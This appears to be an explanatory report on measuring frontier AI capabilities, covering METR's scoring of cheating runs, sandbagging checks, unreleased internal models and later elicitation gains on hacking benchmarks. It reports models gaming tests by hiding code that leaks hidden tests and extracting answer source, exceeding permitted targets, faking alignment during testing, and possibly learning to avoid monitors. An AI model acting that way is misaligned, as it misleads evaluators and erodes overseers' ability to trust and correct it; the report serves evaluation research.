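METR counts both exploiting bugs in the test and using strategies that the task forbids as cheating. It uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review. If a run passed only because of clear cheating, METR re-scores it as a failure.

For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a monitor based on GPT-5 checked 385 runs and flagged 27 for possible cheating. Human reviewers decided that 14 were real cheating and cleared the other 13, which METR would have wrongly penalised if it had relied on the monitor alone. The monitor had caught 95% of known cheating by other models, so it probably missed few cases here if this model cheated in similar ways.

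Those 14 runs made up about 4% of the total, but re-scoring them lowered the time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. Counting the cheating as success and also removing the seven problem tasks would have raised it to about 5 hours 15 minutes, nearly twice the published figure. METR considered even this longer horizon far from concerning, so how it scored cheating didn't affect its conclusion about risk.

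#### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

The same decision mattered far more for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any public model it had tested in the ReAct scaffold. In its intermediate submissions for one task, the model hid code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways.

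| Treatment of runs with detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times. It passes honestly three times, fails honestly three times and cheats four times. Its success rate is 30% if the evaluator counts cheating as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards the runs with cheating and 70% if the evaluator counts cheating as success.

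Counting cheating as failure assumes the model would have failed an honest attempt. That makes sense for someone who wants the work done, because a program that only fools the tests is useless. But the resulting estimate of ability will be too low if the model could have done the task without cheating. It may be too high if METR missed some of the cheating, so the 11.3 hours is not a guaranteed lower bound.

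Discarding the runs assumes that, had the model been honest, it would have done about as well in them as in its other attempts. But a model may cheat mainly when it is stuck, in which case the remaining runs would include too many of the tasks it found easy and the horizon would be too high. For GPT-5.6 Sol, discarding the runs also left no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. The top of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work, so an evaluator can learn very little from the 71-hour estimate.

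Counting cheating as success credits a model with an ability it hasn't shown, because finding a weakness in the testing system isn't evidence that the model could have built the software the task asked for. Finding the weakness does take skill, and someone assessing hacking ability might want to give credit for it. Counting cheating as success also turns so many failures on long tasks into passes that the fitted curve doesn't fall to 50% until far beyond the longest tasks in METR's suite.

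If METR had caught every case of cheating, the horizon for honest work would probably lie between 11.3 and 270 hours, a 24-fold range, apart from sampling error. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the same two rules differed by a factor of only 1.4. Saturation probably explains part of the increase, since re-scoring a few long runs can greatly change a strong model's horizon.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* pointed out that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Mythos. METR's other evidence therefore fits the lower end of the range better than the upper end, but it can't show how much the usual scoring rule understated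 the model's ability.

METR thinks the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of a task can also change how often a model cheats. Two evaluators could therefore get different time horizons for the same model because one stated the rules more clearly. Closing the loopholes and rerunning the affected tasks would be better than any of the scoring rules, but this takes time and a strong model may find new loopholes.

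The tendency also appeared outside METR's tests, at a low rate. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what a user intended. Transformer reports that in about one in 400 real coding tasks from OpenAI employees, GPT-5.6 Sol did something a user would strongly object to.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a related test, which gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, while the later GPT-6 Astra never did. If Astra also cheats less on capability tests, the choice of scoring rule should affect its horizon less. This result doesn't settle whether it does, because staying within a permitted target is different from following the rules of a coding task.

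### Deliberate underperformance

A model could also try to score low, for example because it expects a high score to lead to restrictions. Evaluators call this sandbagging. It would undermine a claim of inability more than a broken task would, because giving the model better tools and a larger budget might not raise its score.

METR looked for signs of it in 81 runs by two versions of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, all with visible reasoning. Staff read 30 of them and used a monitor on the other 51. The monitor flagged seven runs, but reviewers found that all seven were false alarms.

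This is useful evidence, but only 31 of the runs came from a capability test, RE-Bench, and the rest came from scenarios about harmful or subversive behaviour. Finding no cases in 31 independent runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%, at 95% confidence. The monitor had also caught only 79% of artificial examples from METR's *MALT* (2025), a collection of labelled agent runs that includes cheating and deliberate underperformance. If it missed the same proportion here, the limit would rise to about 12%. Both figures assume that a model holding back would reveal this in its written reasoning.

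METR had other reasons to think the score was roughly right. It was close to the trend from earlier models and matched OpenAI's expectations, so a model hiding a large jump in ability would have had to hold back on many different tests. OpenAI also said it hadn't artificially suppressed the relevant abilities or trained the model to hide its reasoning. METR did not verify those statements, and it called its own evidence on underperformance weak.

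There is no good estimate of how often the models of late 2026 deliberately underperform on tests. The clearest demonstrations come from experiments in which researchers gave a model a reason to do badly or trained it to do so. These show that models can do this, but not that it is common in ordinary tests. METR warned in February that capable models may hold back on evaluations, and has improved its monitors for detecting this.

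#### Knowing about the test

A model can know that it is being tested and still do its best, so awareness of a test doesn't show that the model is sandbagging. METR thought that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could easily recognise a METR task, yet found no sign that it held back. METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment, but that model cheated to raise its score. To show that awareness lowers performance, an evaluator would need to compare results on similar tasks that the model does and doesn't recognise as tests.

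A model's written remarks about being tested also don't reliably show what it has noticed. According to Transformer, Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI acknowledged in its system card that Sol may have recognised fewer tests, or may have recognised them without mentioning it.

A model can also change its behaviour during a test without underperforming. In 2024, Apollo strongly pushed o1-preview towards one goal and let it discover that its developers had another. The model sometimes chose the developers' preferred option during testing so that it could pursue its own goal once deployed. This is a serious problem for tests of a model's intentions, but it doesn't show that the model hid how well it could write software.

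#### Can fine-tuning recover a hidden ability?

Evaluators can use fine-tuning to look for hidden ability without first proving that the model is holding back. They train the model further, either on good examples of the work or by rewarding success, and then test it again.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. Training on a few high-quality examples often recovered it fully, and training on one hidden ability could also bring back others. Rewarding success without providing examples often worked too, but less reliably.

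Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, where one team trained some models to underperform and another tried to identify them. The second team couldn't reliably identify them, but further training consistently restored their full performance, even with a single correct example. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so a gain after further training doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. This matters little to an evaluator who only wants to know what the model can do, because either kind of gain shows that the original score was too low.

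These results are encouraging, but they come from models that researchers had trained to hide an ability. A model that held back for reasons of its own might resist more. Good examples are harder to get for the tasks in an autonomy test, because a correct solution to a task that takes an expert two days is expensive to produce, and for work beyond human ability there may be no good examples. Outside evaluators also need the developer's permission to fine-tune an unreleased model. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR raised the related problem that a future model might show fewer signs of misbehaviour only because it had learned to avoid detection. It said a traditional pre-release evaluation can't rule this out, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

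## How far ahead are models that have not been released?

Even a flawless test covers only the models an evaluator can access. AI companies use new models in their own work before anyone else can, so a published score may describe a model that its maker has already replaced. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that there is no standard procedure for reporting on such use. California requires developers to send it quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, but doesn't specify what they must disclose about the models. Outsiders usually learn when internal use began only if the company chooses to tell them.

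This section is about internal models, which a company's staff can use and the public can't. Whether a company uses a model internally is a separate question from whether it has released it. A company may do its most sensitive work with a model that anyone can buy, and it may have an unreleased model that hardly any of its staff use yet.

### Three delays

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented case. Anthropic staff could first use an early version on 24 February 2026, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic had spent the previous 24 hours checking whether the model was likely to damage the company's internal systems. Six weeks later, on 7 April, it gave access to a small number of partners that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only. Anthropic withheld the model from general release largely because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major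 operating systems and web browsers.

The public first got access to a model of this class on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. That was nine weeks after the restricted release of Mythos Preview and 15 weeks after staff first had access. Because Fable 5 was an updated model, these figures show how long the public waited for this level of ability, not for Mythos Preview itself.

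Published evaluations also lagged. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR tested an early version of the model during a limited window in March. METR published its estimate in May, about a month after the restricted release and at least nine weeks after internal use began. Throughout April, Opus 4.6 was the strongest Anthropic model with a published METR horizon. AISI published its cyber results for Mythos Preview sooner, in April.

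| Delay | Models | Dates (2026) | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use to first release | Mythos Preview | 24 February to 7 April | 6 weeks |
| Restricted to general release | Mythos Preview, then Fable 5 | 7 April to 9 June | 9 weeks |
| Restricted to general release | Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | both 1 September | none |
| Release to METR's estimate | Opus 4.6 | February | about 2 weeks |
| Release to METR's estimate | Mythos Preview | 7 April to May | about a month |
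| Internal use to outside review | Anthropic's models as of 15 July | 15 July to 5 November | 16 weeks |

There are fewer exact dates for 2025. METR's timetable for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows only that the final version existed for at least a week before release. Some delays were much longer. After GPT-5's launch in August 2025, Acharya and Delaney wrote in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that OpenAI had another model that had reached gold-medal standard in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition, but would not release it for months. OpenAI had also spent six months on safety work and other preparation before releasing GPT-4 in 2023.

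The wait between restricted and general release has since partly disappeared, because Anthropic now releases each model of this class in two forms on the same day. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes them as one model with different safeguards. The first such pair was Fable 5, the public version, and Mythos 5, the restricted one. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article on that release, Fable 5 doesn't respond to prompts about security, biology or chemistry, and gives deliberately worse answers about building cutting-edge AI. A programmer who wants help with a website gets the full model at once, but on the restricted subjects the public version never catches up with the restricted one.

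The longest delay in the table also had the most obvious consequences. In August, Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models as they stood on 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on 5 November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks had been low, but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If they had, the public learned of it almost four months after 15 July.

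### What a lead in months is worth

A lead can be converted into a difference in time horizon. If horizons double every *D* months, a model that is *L* months ahead should have a longer horizon by a factor of

$$\frac{h_{\text{internal}}}{h_{\text{public}}} = 2^{L/D}$$

The table uses METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months and, for comparison, its original seven months.

| Lead | Ratio of horizons, 3.6-month doubling | Ratio of horizons, 7-month doubling |
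|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks (Mythos Preview, internal use to restricted release) | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 3 months | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 15 weeks (Mythos Preview's internal use to Fable 5) | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 1.8 |

A three-month lead would lengthen a 12-hour horizon to about 21 hours, and a six-month lead would lengthen it to about 38. The effect on any one task is smaller than these ratios suggest. On a task that the public model completes half the time, a model three months ahead would succeed about 64% of the time with a slope of 1, like Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, or about 59% with the shallower slope estimated for Opus 4.6. A model six months ahead would succeed about 76% of the time with the first slope and 67% with the second.

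Even an evaluator with full access to the internal model could hardly detect such a difference with METR's older suite, so early access helps much less if the test is saturated.

The formula also assumes steady growth, but growth comes in jumps as new models arrive. Starting from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in early February, it predicts about 18 hours by 7 April. METR's estimate of at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview is consistent with that prediction, but also with a much larger jump.

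### What METR found inside four companies

For its first Frontier Risk Report, which covered February and March 2026, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies also shared non-public information about how they used these models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises what the agents could do.

The agents were already doing significant engineering work at the companies. When progress was easy to verify, they completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. METR's examples are rebuilding existing software, finding security flaws and making programs run faster. The agents were much weaker when a task required strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating what an adversary would do.

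METR based these findings on six benchmarks, public information and the companies' accounts. It also set eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to figuring out how to mimic sunlight. These avoid some of the problems of saturated benchmarks because an agent can keep improving its answer, but eight tasks are too few to give a reliable success rate.

Projects of days or weeks are much longer than the 12-hour horizon METR had published for Opus 4.6 in February. But these projects, such as those in MirrorCode, came from the kinds of work that suit agents best, so their length doesn't show that the internal models were far ahead of public ones. METR's summary gives no figure for the lead. Running public and internal models on the same eight challenges, with the same token budget, would measure it directly.

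### Twice the pace at Anthropic

Later in the year, METR carried out a longer review at Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined whether AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

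METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though it said that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. This claim is broader than METR's, which may not apply to work with vague goals.

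The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A three-month lead is therefore now about as large a gap in scores as a six-month lead was before.

Unreleased models contributed to that estimate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares it with an earlier figure of about 1.7 from an Anthropic system card and attributes the rise to recent internal models. He argues that the public models alone could suggest one jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. With the internal models added, a single jump no longer fits the data. However, both figures lie well within METR's interval, so the change from 1.7 to 1.9 is small compared with the uncertainty.

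Other choices affect the estimate more. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR suggests this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. In the first case, part of the apparent acceleration comes from the low baseline.

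METR's assessment also relied heavily on Anthropic's own scores, because METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's unreleased models or internal systems. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, even to people who could read it. Readers can check the reasoning about the index, but they have to trust METR's judgement on the rest.

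METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the higher pace. It guesses that AI now accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, although other factors probably influenced the initial rise in late 2025.

Anthropic's August report shows how much readers can miss without the private version. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but still thought the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from data in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, so the public statement was accurate for that indicator but gave readers little sense of how close it was to two.

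### Are Anthropic's researchers twelve times faster?

Anthropic staff have informally estimated that internal models make them about 12 times more productive. Cotra (2026) reports this figure in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* and compares it with her own rough calculation. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not read the redacted material.

Cotra's calculation starts from the doubling in overall progress and works back to the amount of extra research labour it would require. Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better methods, which researchers discover. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to supply all the acceleration. To double total progress, methods would have to improve three times as fast if they used to provide half of the growth in capability, or two and a half times as fast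 if they used to provide two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the speedup and AI's share of it.

Discovering better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

$$R = \sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{experiment compute}}$$

Here *R* is the rate at which researchers improve their methods. With experiment compute unchanged, doubling *R* requires four times as much labour, and tripling it requires nine times as much. New ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the faster pace for several months would require even more labour. Cotra estimates about 10, though she considers substantially higher or lower figures plausible.

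The match with the staff's figure of 12 is weak confirmation, because other reasonable assumptions give very different answers. In April, Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would need an uplift roughly ten times the fourfold one its staff then reported. By that estimate, a 12-fold uplift would be far too small to double the pace.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the results provided little evidence about risk. Its reasons included the small sample, the coarse answer options and how Anthropic framed the survey. METR also cited its own earlier research, which found that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

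People may also mean different things by "four times more productive". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives it a strict meaning, that AI helps as much as if each employee could do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. Redwood considered it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were having that effect. A looser meaning, such as finishing a piece of code in a quarter of the time, is easier to believe but is much weaker evidence about the pace of research.

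Records of output don't rely on self-assessment, but they may measure the wrong thing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that daily lines of code per engineer had risen eightfold by the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality.

Even a perfectly measured speedup would not measure autonomy. An engineer who directs ten agents and corrects them every few minutes may get a lot done even if none of the agents could finish the job alone.

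These weaknesses don't make the outsiders' guesses any better. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial one either.

### Signs in public

Some evidence of strong internal models comes from press reports rather than formal assessments. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones, and that recent advances had shocked researchers (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). With so many sources, the claim is hard to dismiss as one employee's exaggeration, but "far more powerful" is too imprecise to convert into a lead in months.

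Mathematical results are easier to check. In November, an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. The proof was produced with an unreleased "research" version of Claude. An unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. These results show that the companies could do things with internal models that nobody had done before.

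They don't show how much of the achievement was due to a better model. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says that companies run their AIs with something like 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users do, and so can do more even with the same model. His figure is a rough guess, but larger token budgets improved results on FrontierMath, which makes his explanation plausible. Running the best public model on the same problems, at the same cost, would show how much was due to a better model and how much to more compute.

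### Specialised, unfinished or expensive

Sceptics doubt that an impressive internal model means unreleased models are far more autonomous than released ones, partly because the model may be good at only one thing. OpenAI's competition model of 2025 was known for mathematics, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came from a version of Claude meant for research. Neither result shows how long a software project the model could finish alone. This objection is much weaker for Mythos Preview. Anthropic found it substantially better than its earlier models in software engineering, reasoning and computer use, and partners were using it before the public had anything similar. Mills's sources also describe advances outside mathematics, in science, cybersecurity and AI research.

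An internal model may also be unfinished. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview in February, and the model was still improving between the two versions that AISI tested on The Last Ones. Counting a lead from the first day of internal use exaggerates it somewhat, because the company didn't yet have the model it eventually released. The lead before Mythos Preview's restricted release was therefore probably shorter than six weeks.

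Cost is a more serious limitation, but it may be temporary. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests that it was about five times larger. A company that trains an unusually large model gets future capabilities early but can't keep growing its models at that rate. Yet *Behold Mythos!* puts the price of Fable 5, two months later, at about half that of Mythos Preview. Price also matters less inside the company, which doesn't pay its own retail prices and can reserve the model for its most valuable work.

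Todd adds that Anthropic had been behind on the Epoch index, so Mythos Preview may partly have been catching up. A company's unreleased model can be far ahead of its public ones without being far ahead of other companies' models. Within weeks of the restricted release, Mythos Preview led OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by only one task on AISI's six longest capture-the-flag tasks. But the test was close to saturated, so it could have hidden a larger difference.

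The dated cases therefore support leads of a few weeks to a few months, enough to lengthen the horizon by a factor of about 1.3 to 2. Leads of six months or more are plausible for particular models, but there is less public evidence for them. The dated cases are also a biased sample, because most are models that a company eventually released and chose to describe.

Future leads could last longer. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected public release. The paper adds that companies could sell weaker versions and keep the full capabilities for themselves. Anthropic now does something close to this with Fable's answers about building AI. Mills reports that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are debating whether to stop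 releasing their frontier models altogether. If a company stopped releasing models for a year while horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon of its best internal model would be about ten times that of its best public one.

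## How often has later work revealed abilities missed at release?

Once a model is released, outsiders can retest it with better tools and see whether its first evaluation missed anything. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) argues that this has happened more than once and that some early tests "dramatically underestimated" AI's hacking ability. But many of the best-known comparisons also change the model or the tasks, so counting them fairly requires a strict rule.

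A fair comparison requires two scores for the same model on the same or equivalent tasks. The second score must come later, and it must be clear what changed in the elicitation. The first can come from the original evaluation or from a later team's rerun of the original method, because some teams ran an old test on models that the test's creators had never tried.

This rule excludes all gains from newer models, including the improvement between the two versions of Mythos Preview that AISI tested. It also excludes experiments planned as a single comparison, such as the budget sweeps, because no earlier evaluation had missed anything. METR's improvement of o1-preview's results is excluded because METR adapted the scaffold before publishing any results. Recalculations such as those in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) are excluded because they change a model's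 time horizon without rerunning the model on any task.

### Project Naptime

In April 2024, Meta published *CYBERSECEVAL 2*, a set of security tests for language models. One test asked models to exploit buffer overflows, where a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. The model received the program's source code and had to reply with a single string that would trigger the overflow. It couldn't write out its reasoning or run the program. No model did well, and Meta concluded that language models weren't yet likely to disrupt this kind of attack or defence.

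Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, tried the same tests with an agent called Naptime. It gave the model a code browser, a debugger and a way to run Python, and allowed up to 16 steps per attempt. On the buffer overflow test, GPT-4 Turbo had scored 0.05 out of 1 in Meta's paper, but with Naptime it scored 0.71 with one attempt and 1.00 with 20. Twenty attempts with Meta's original prompt reached only 0.20, all of it partial credit, so nearly all the gain came from the tools and the room to reason.

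In the other test, the model must find an input that makes a program crash. The gain here was smaller than the announcement suggests. Its headline gives a rise from 0.24 to 0.76, although GPT-4 Turbo itself first scored 0.16. But Glazunov and Brand found that many of the programs crashed on any character that wasn't a letter or digit, an easy solution Meta hadn't intended. With that shortcut removed, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.12 to 0.55.

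The Naptime agent accounted for only about half of this rise. Adding a tool that detects memory errors, which makes crashes easier to catch, raised the score from 0.12 to 0.26. Making 20 attempts raised it to 0.32, and switching to Naptime, still with 20 attempts, raised it to 0.55. With a single attempt and the error detector, Naptime raised GPT-4 Turbo's score only from 0.26 to 0.32. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly worse with Naptime than without it.

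Naptime also did little for GPT-3.5 Turbo on buffer overflows, where the model scored 0.19 over 20 attempts with Meta's prompt and 0.21 in Naptime. Glazunov and Brand think a model needs a certain level of skill to chain several tools together. But a model can also score low because the prompt lacks an instruction. When they added a sentence telling Gemini 1.5 Flash to find and exploit a vulnerability, its score on the same test rose from 0.26 to 0.72.

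### Five weeks on InterCode-CTF

InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 hacking challenges at high-school level. Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, reported solving 95% of them, compared with 29% and 40% in earlier studies. All three figures come from different models. Google DeepMind's 29% was for Gemini 1.0, the original 40% was for GPT-4, and the 95% came from GPT-4o with o1-preview doing the planning. (Petrov and Volkov later attributed the 40% to GPT-4o, apparently by mistake.)

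The tasks differed too. Turtayev and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies AI's hacking ability, left out 15 challenges they considered unsolvable in their setup, mostly because they relied on web pages that were no longer available. This exclusion alone would raise GPT-4's original score from 40% to 47%, if all 40 tasks it solved were among the remaining 85.

The paper does contain a fair comparison for GPT-4o. With the original InterCode agent, which stops after 10 actions and shows the model only its last five, GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 tasks. After about five weeks of work on the agent, GPT-4o solved 79 without help from any other model. The second figure allows five attempts at each task, but GPT-4o solved only 43 with the original agent even when given ten attempts, so at least 36 of the 53 extra solutions came from improvements to the agent.

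These improvements were simple. The new agent wrote down its reasoning before each action, made a plan partway through and kept its full history. The team also installed software that the model had tried to use and found missing. The full version solved 81 tasks, and undoing any one change made little difference. The agent solved 78 without the planning step, 78 without the extra software and 77 with 10 turns instead of 30. The largest drop, to 73, came from going back to the old way of reading the model's commands. A more elaborate method, which explored several lines of attack in parallel, did no better than the simple agent.

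Some of the solutions may have come from memory. When the team told an agent to submit answers without doing the tasks, it got nine right. Seven of those seemed simple enough to solve in a step or two, but the team couldn't rule out that OpenAI had trained its models on part of the benchmark. Without all nine, GPT-4o would still have solved at least 70 of the remaining 76, so these tasks can't explain the result.

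### A famous gain without a first score

ARC-AGI is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. Its creator, François Chollet, designed it to resist memorisation, and many people cited it as evidence that language models couldn't reason. In June 2024, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research got GPT-4o to solve 50% of a sample of the public test puzzles, as he describes in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*.

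For each puzzle, GPT-4o wrote about 5,000 short programs that might express the rule. Greenblatt's software ran them on the example grids, picked the 12 most promising and prompted GPT-4o to fix them, which produced about 3,000 more. The software then submitted up to three answers, chosen by a vote among programs that got all the examples right.

Greenblatt's first prompt solved 25% of the puzzles with 1,024 programs per puzzle. Better text descriptions of the grids raised this to 30% with the same number of programs. Pooling all the prompts raised it to 37%, and adding the revision step raised it to 50%. He estimated that the first prompt alone would have needed 1.5 million programs per puzzle to reach 50%, nearly 200 times as many as the full method used.

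Greenblatt's post compared this with a previous record of 34%, but that record was for a private set of puzzles. Commenters pointed out that the system that set it had scored 52% on the public set, so GPT-4o had not beaten it on comparable puzzles. Greenblatt agreed that he wouldn't have claimed the record had he known. His method later topped the leaderboard of a test on puzzles that weren't public, which eased the worry that GPT-4o had seen the answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results* gives 43% for a version with 2,048 programs per puzzle.

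The case doesn't meet the rule because the post has no earlier evaluation of GPT-4o for comparison. But it shows how much a determined person could get out of an existing model in six days for about $40,000. *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* describes how another entrant took first place with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the approach wasn't limited to GPT-4o.

Critics objected that a person had devised the strategy and GPT-4o had only carried it out. Greenblatt replied that GPT-4o could barely see the puzzles, since it misread most grids larger than 8 by 8, and that much of his work was like giving a blind person better tools. Either way, the result is weak evidence about autonomy, because ARC-AGI is not an agentic test and the method needed six days of human design for one type of puzzle. Greenblatt also warned that such gains might not carry over to more realistic tasks.

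### Near misses from 2025

Petrov and Volkov tried to crowdsource elicitation. In March 2025, Palisade Research and the training company Hack The Box held a contest with 20 hacking challenges, a prize fund of $7,500 and separate teams of humans and AI agents. The organisers had set the difficulty so that Palisade's older agent would solve about half. Four of the seven AI agents solved 19 of the 20 challenges.

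Some of the surprise came from a forecasting error rather than missed ability. Palisade's older agent solved 14 of the challenges, so they were easier for AI than the organisers expected. The better agents solved five more. One of those agents took about 500 hours to develop and another took only 17. The contest doesn't count as a re-evaluation because the teams chose their own models, and the paper doesn't report what any one model scored with different agents.

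A second contest, five days later, showed how misleading results from a poor setup can be. Palisade's version of Claude Code had solved 19 of 20 challenges in the first contest but solved 5 of 62 in the second, where the best agent from another team solved 20. About two-thirds of the challenges in the second contest required the agent to interact with other machines, and Palisade hadn't built its agent to do that.

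OpenAI found that GPT-5 was about as good at hacking as OpenAI's older model o3, and that it couldn't complete any of the company's simulated attacks unaided. But in August 2025, the security company XBOW reported that its agent broke into nearly twice as many real targets with GPT-5 as with the models it had used before (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025, *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*). The agent's score on an internal benchmark rose from 55% to 79%.

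That comparison keeps the platform the same and changes the model, the reverse of what the rule requires, and it comes from a company with a product to sell. But it suggests that OpenAI's tests missed something. XBOW's staff had got little benefit from o3 on the same platform, so two models that looked alike in OpenAI's tests performed very differently in XBOW's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also says that outsiders have reportedly used scaffolds to draw more hacking ability out of some models than pre-release tests found.

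### METR's second measurements

METR changed its task suite in January 2026, so many models now have two time horizons, one from each suite. Its table of changes lists both figures for seven of them.

| Model | 2025 suite (minutes) | 2026 suite (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |
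| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |

METR attributes these changes mainly to the new tasks and to chance, not to better elicitation, so they don't count as discoveries of missed ability. This includes the change for GPT-5, whose original estimate was a third below the new one. Six of the seven new figures also lie inside the model's original 95% interval. The exception is the November version of GPT-4, whose horizon fell just below its interval.

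At the same time, METR moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to AISI's Inspect, and compared five models on the old tasks under both systems. This comparison does meet the rule, because the tasks stayed the same while the scaffold and its prompts changed. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly lower under Inspect, and METR reported no significant difference for the other three. It concluded that Vivaria's scaffold had for some reason gotten slightly better performance from those two models. On the new suite, o3's horizon was nearly the same under both systems, so at least part of the loss may have been specific to the old tasks.

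### The count

The table lists 22 comparisons that meet the rule. CyberSecEval 2 scores run from 0 to 1, and the later ones are the best of 20 attempts. The CORE-Bench scores are from before the grading corrections, so that only the scaffold differs.

| Model | Test | First score | Later score | Months between | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | CyberSecEval 2, buffer overflow | 0.05 | 1.00 | 2 | New agent, more attempts |
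| Gemini 1.5 Pro | same | 0.01 | 0.99 | Same study | New agent, more attempts |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | same | 0.00 | 0.72 | Same study | New agent, more attempts, clearer prompt |
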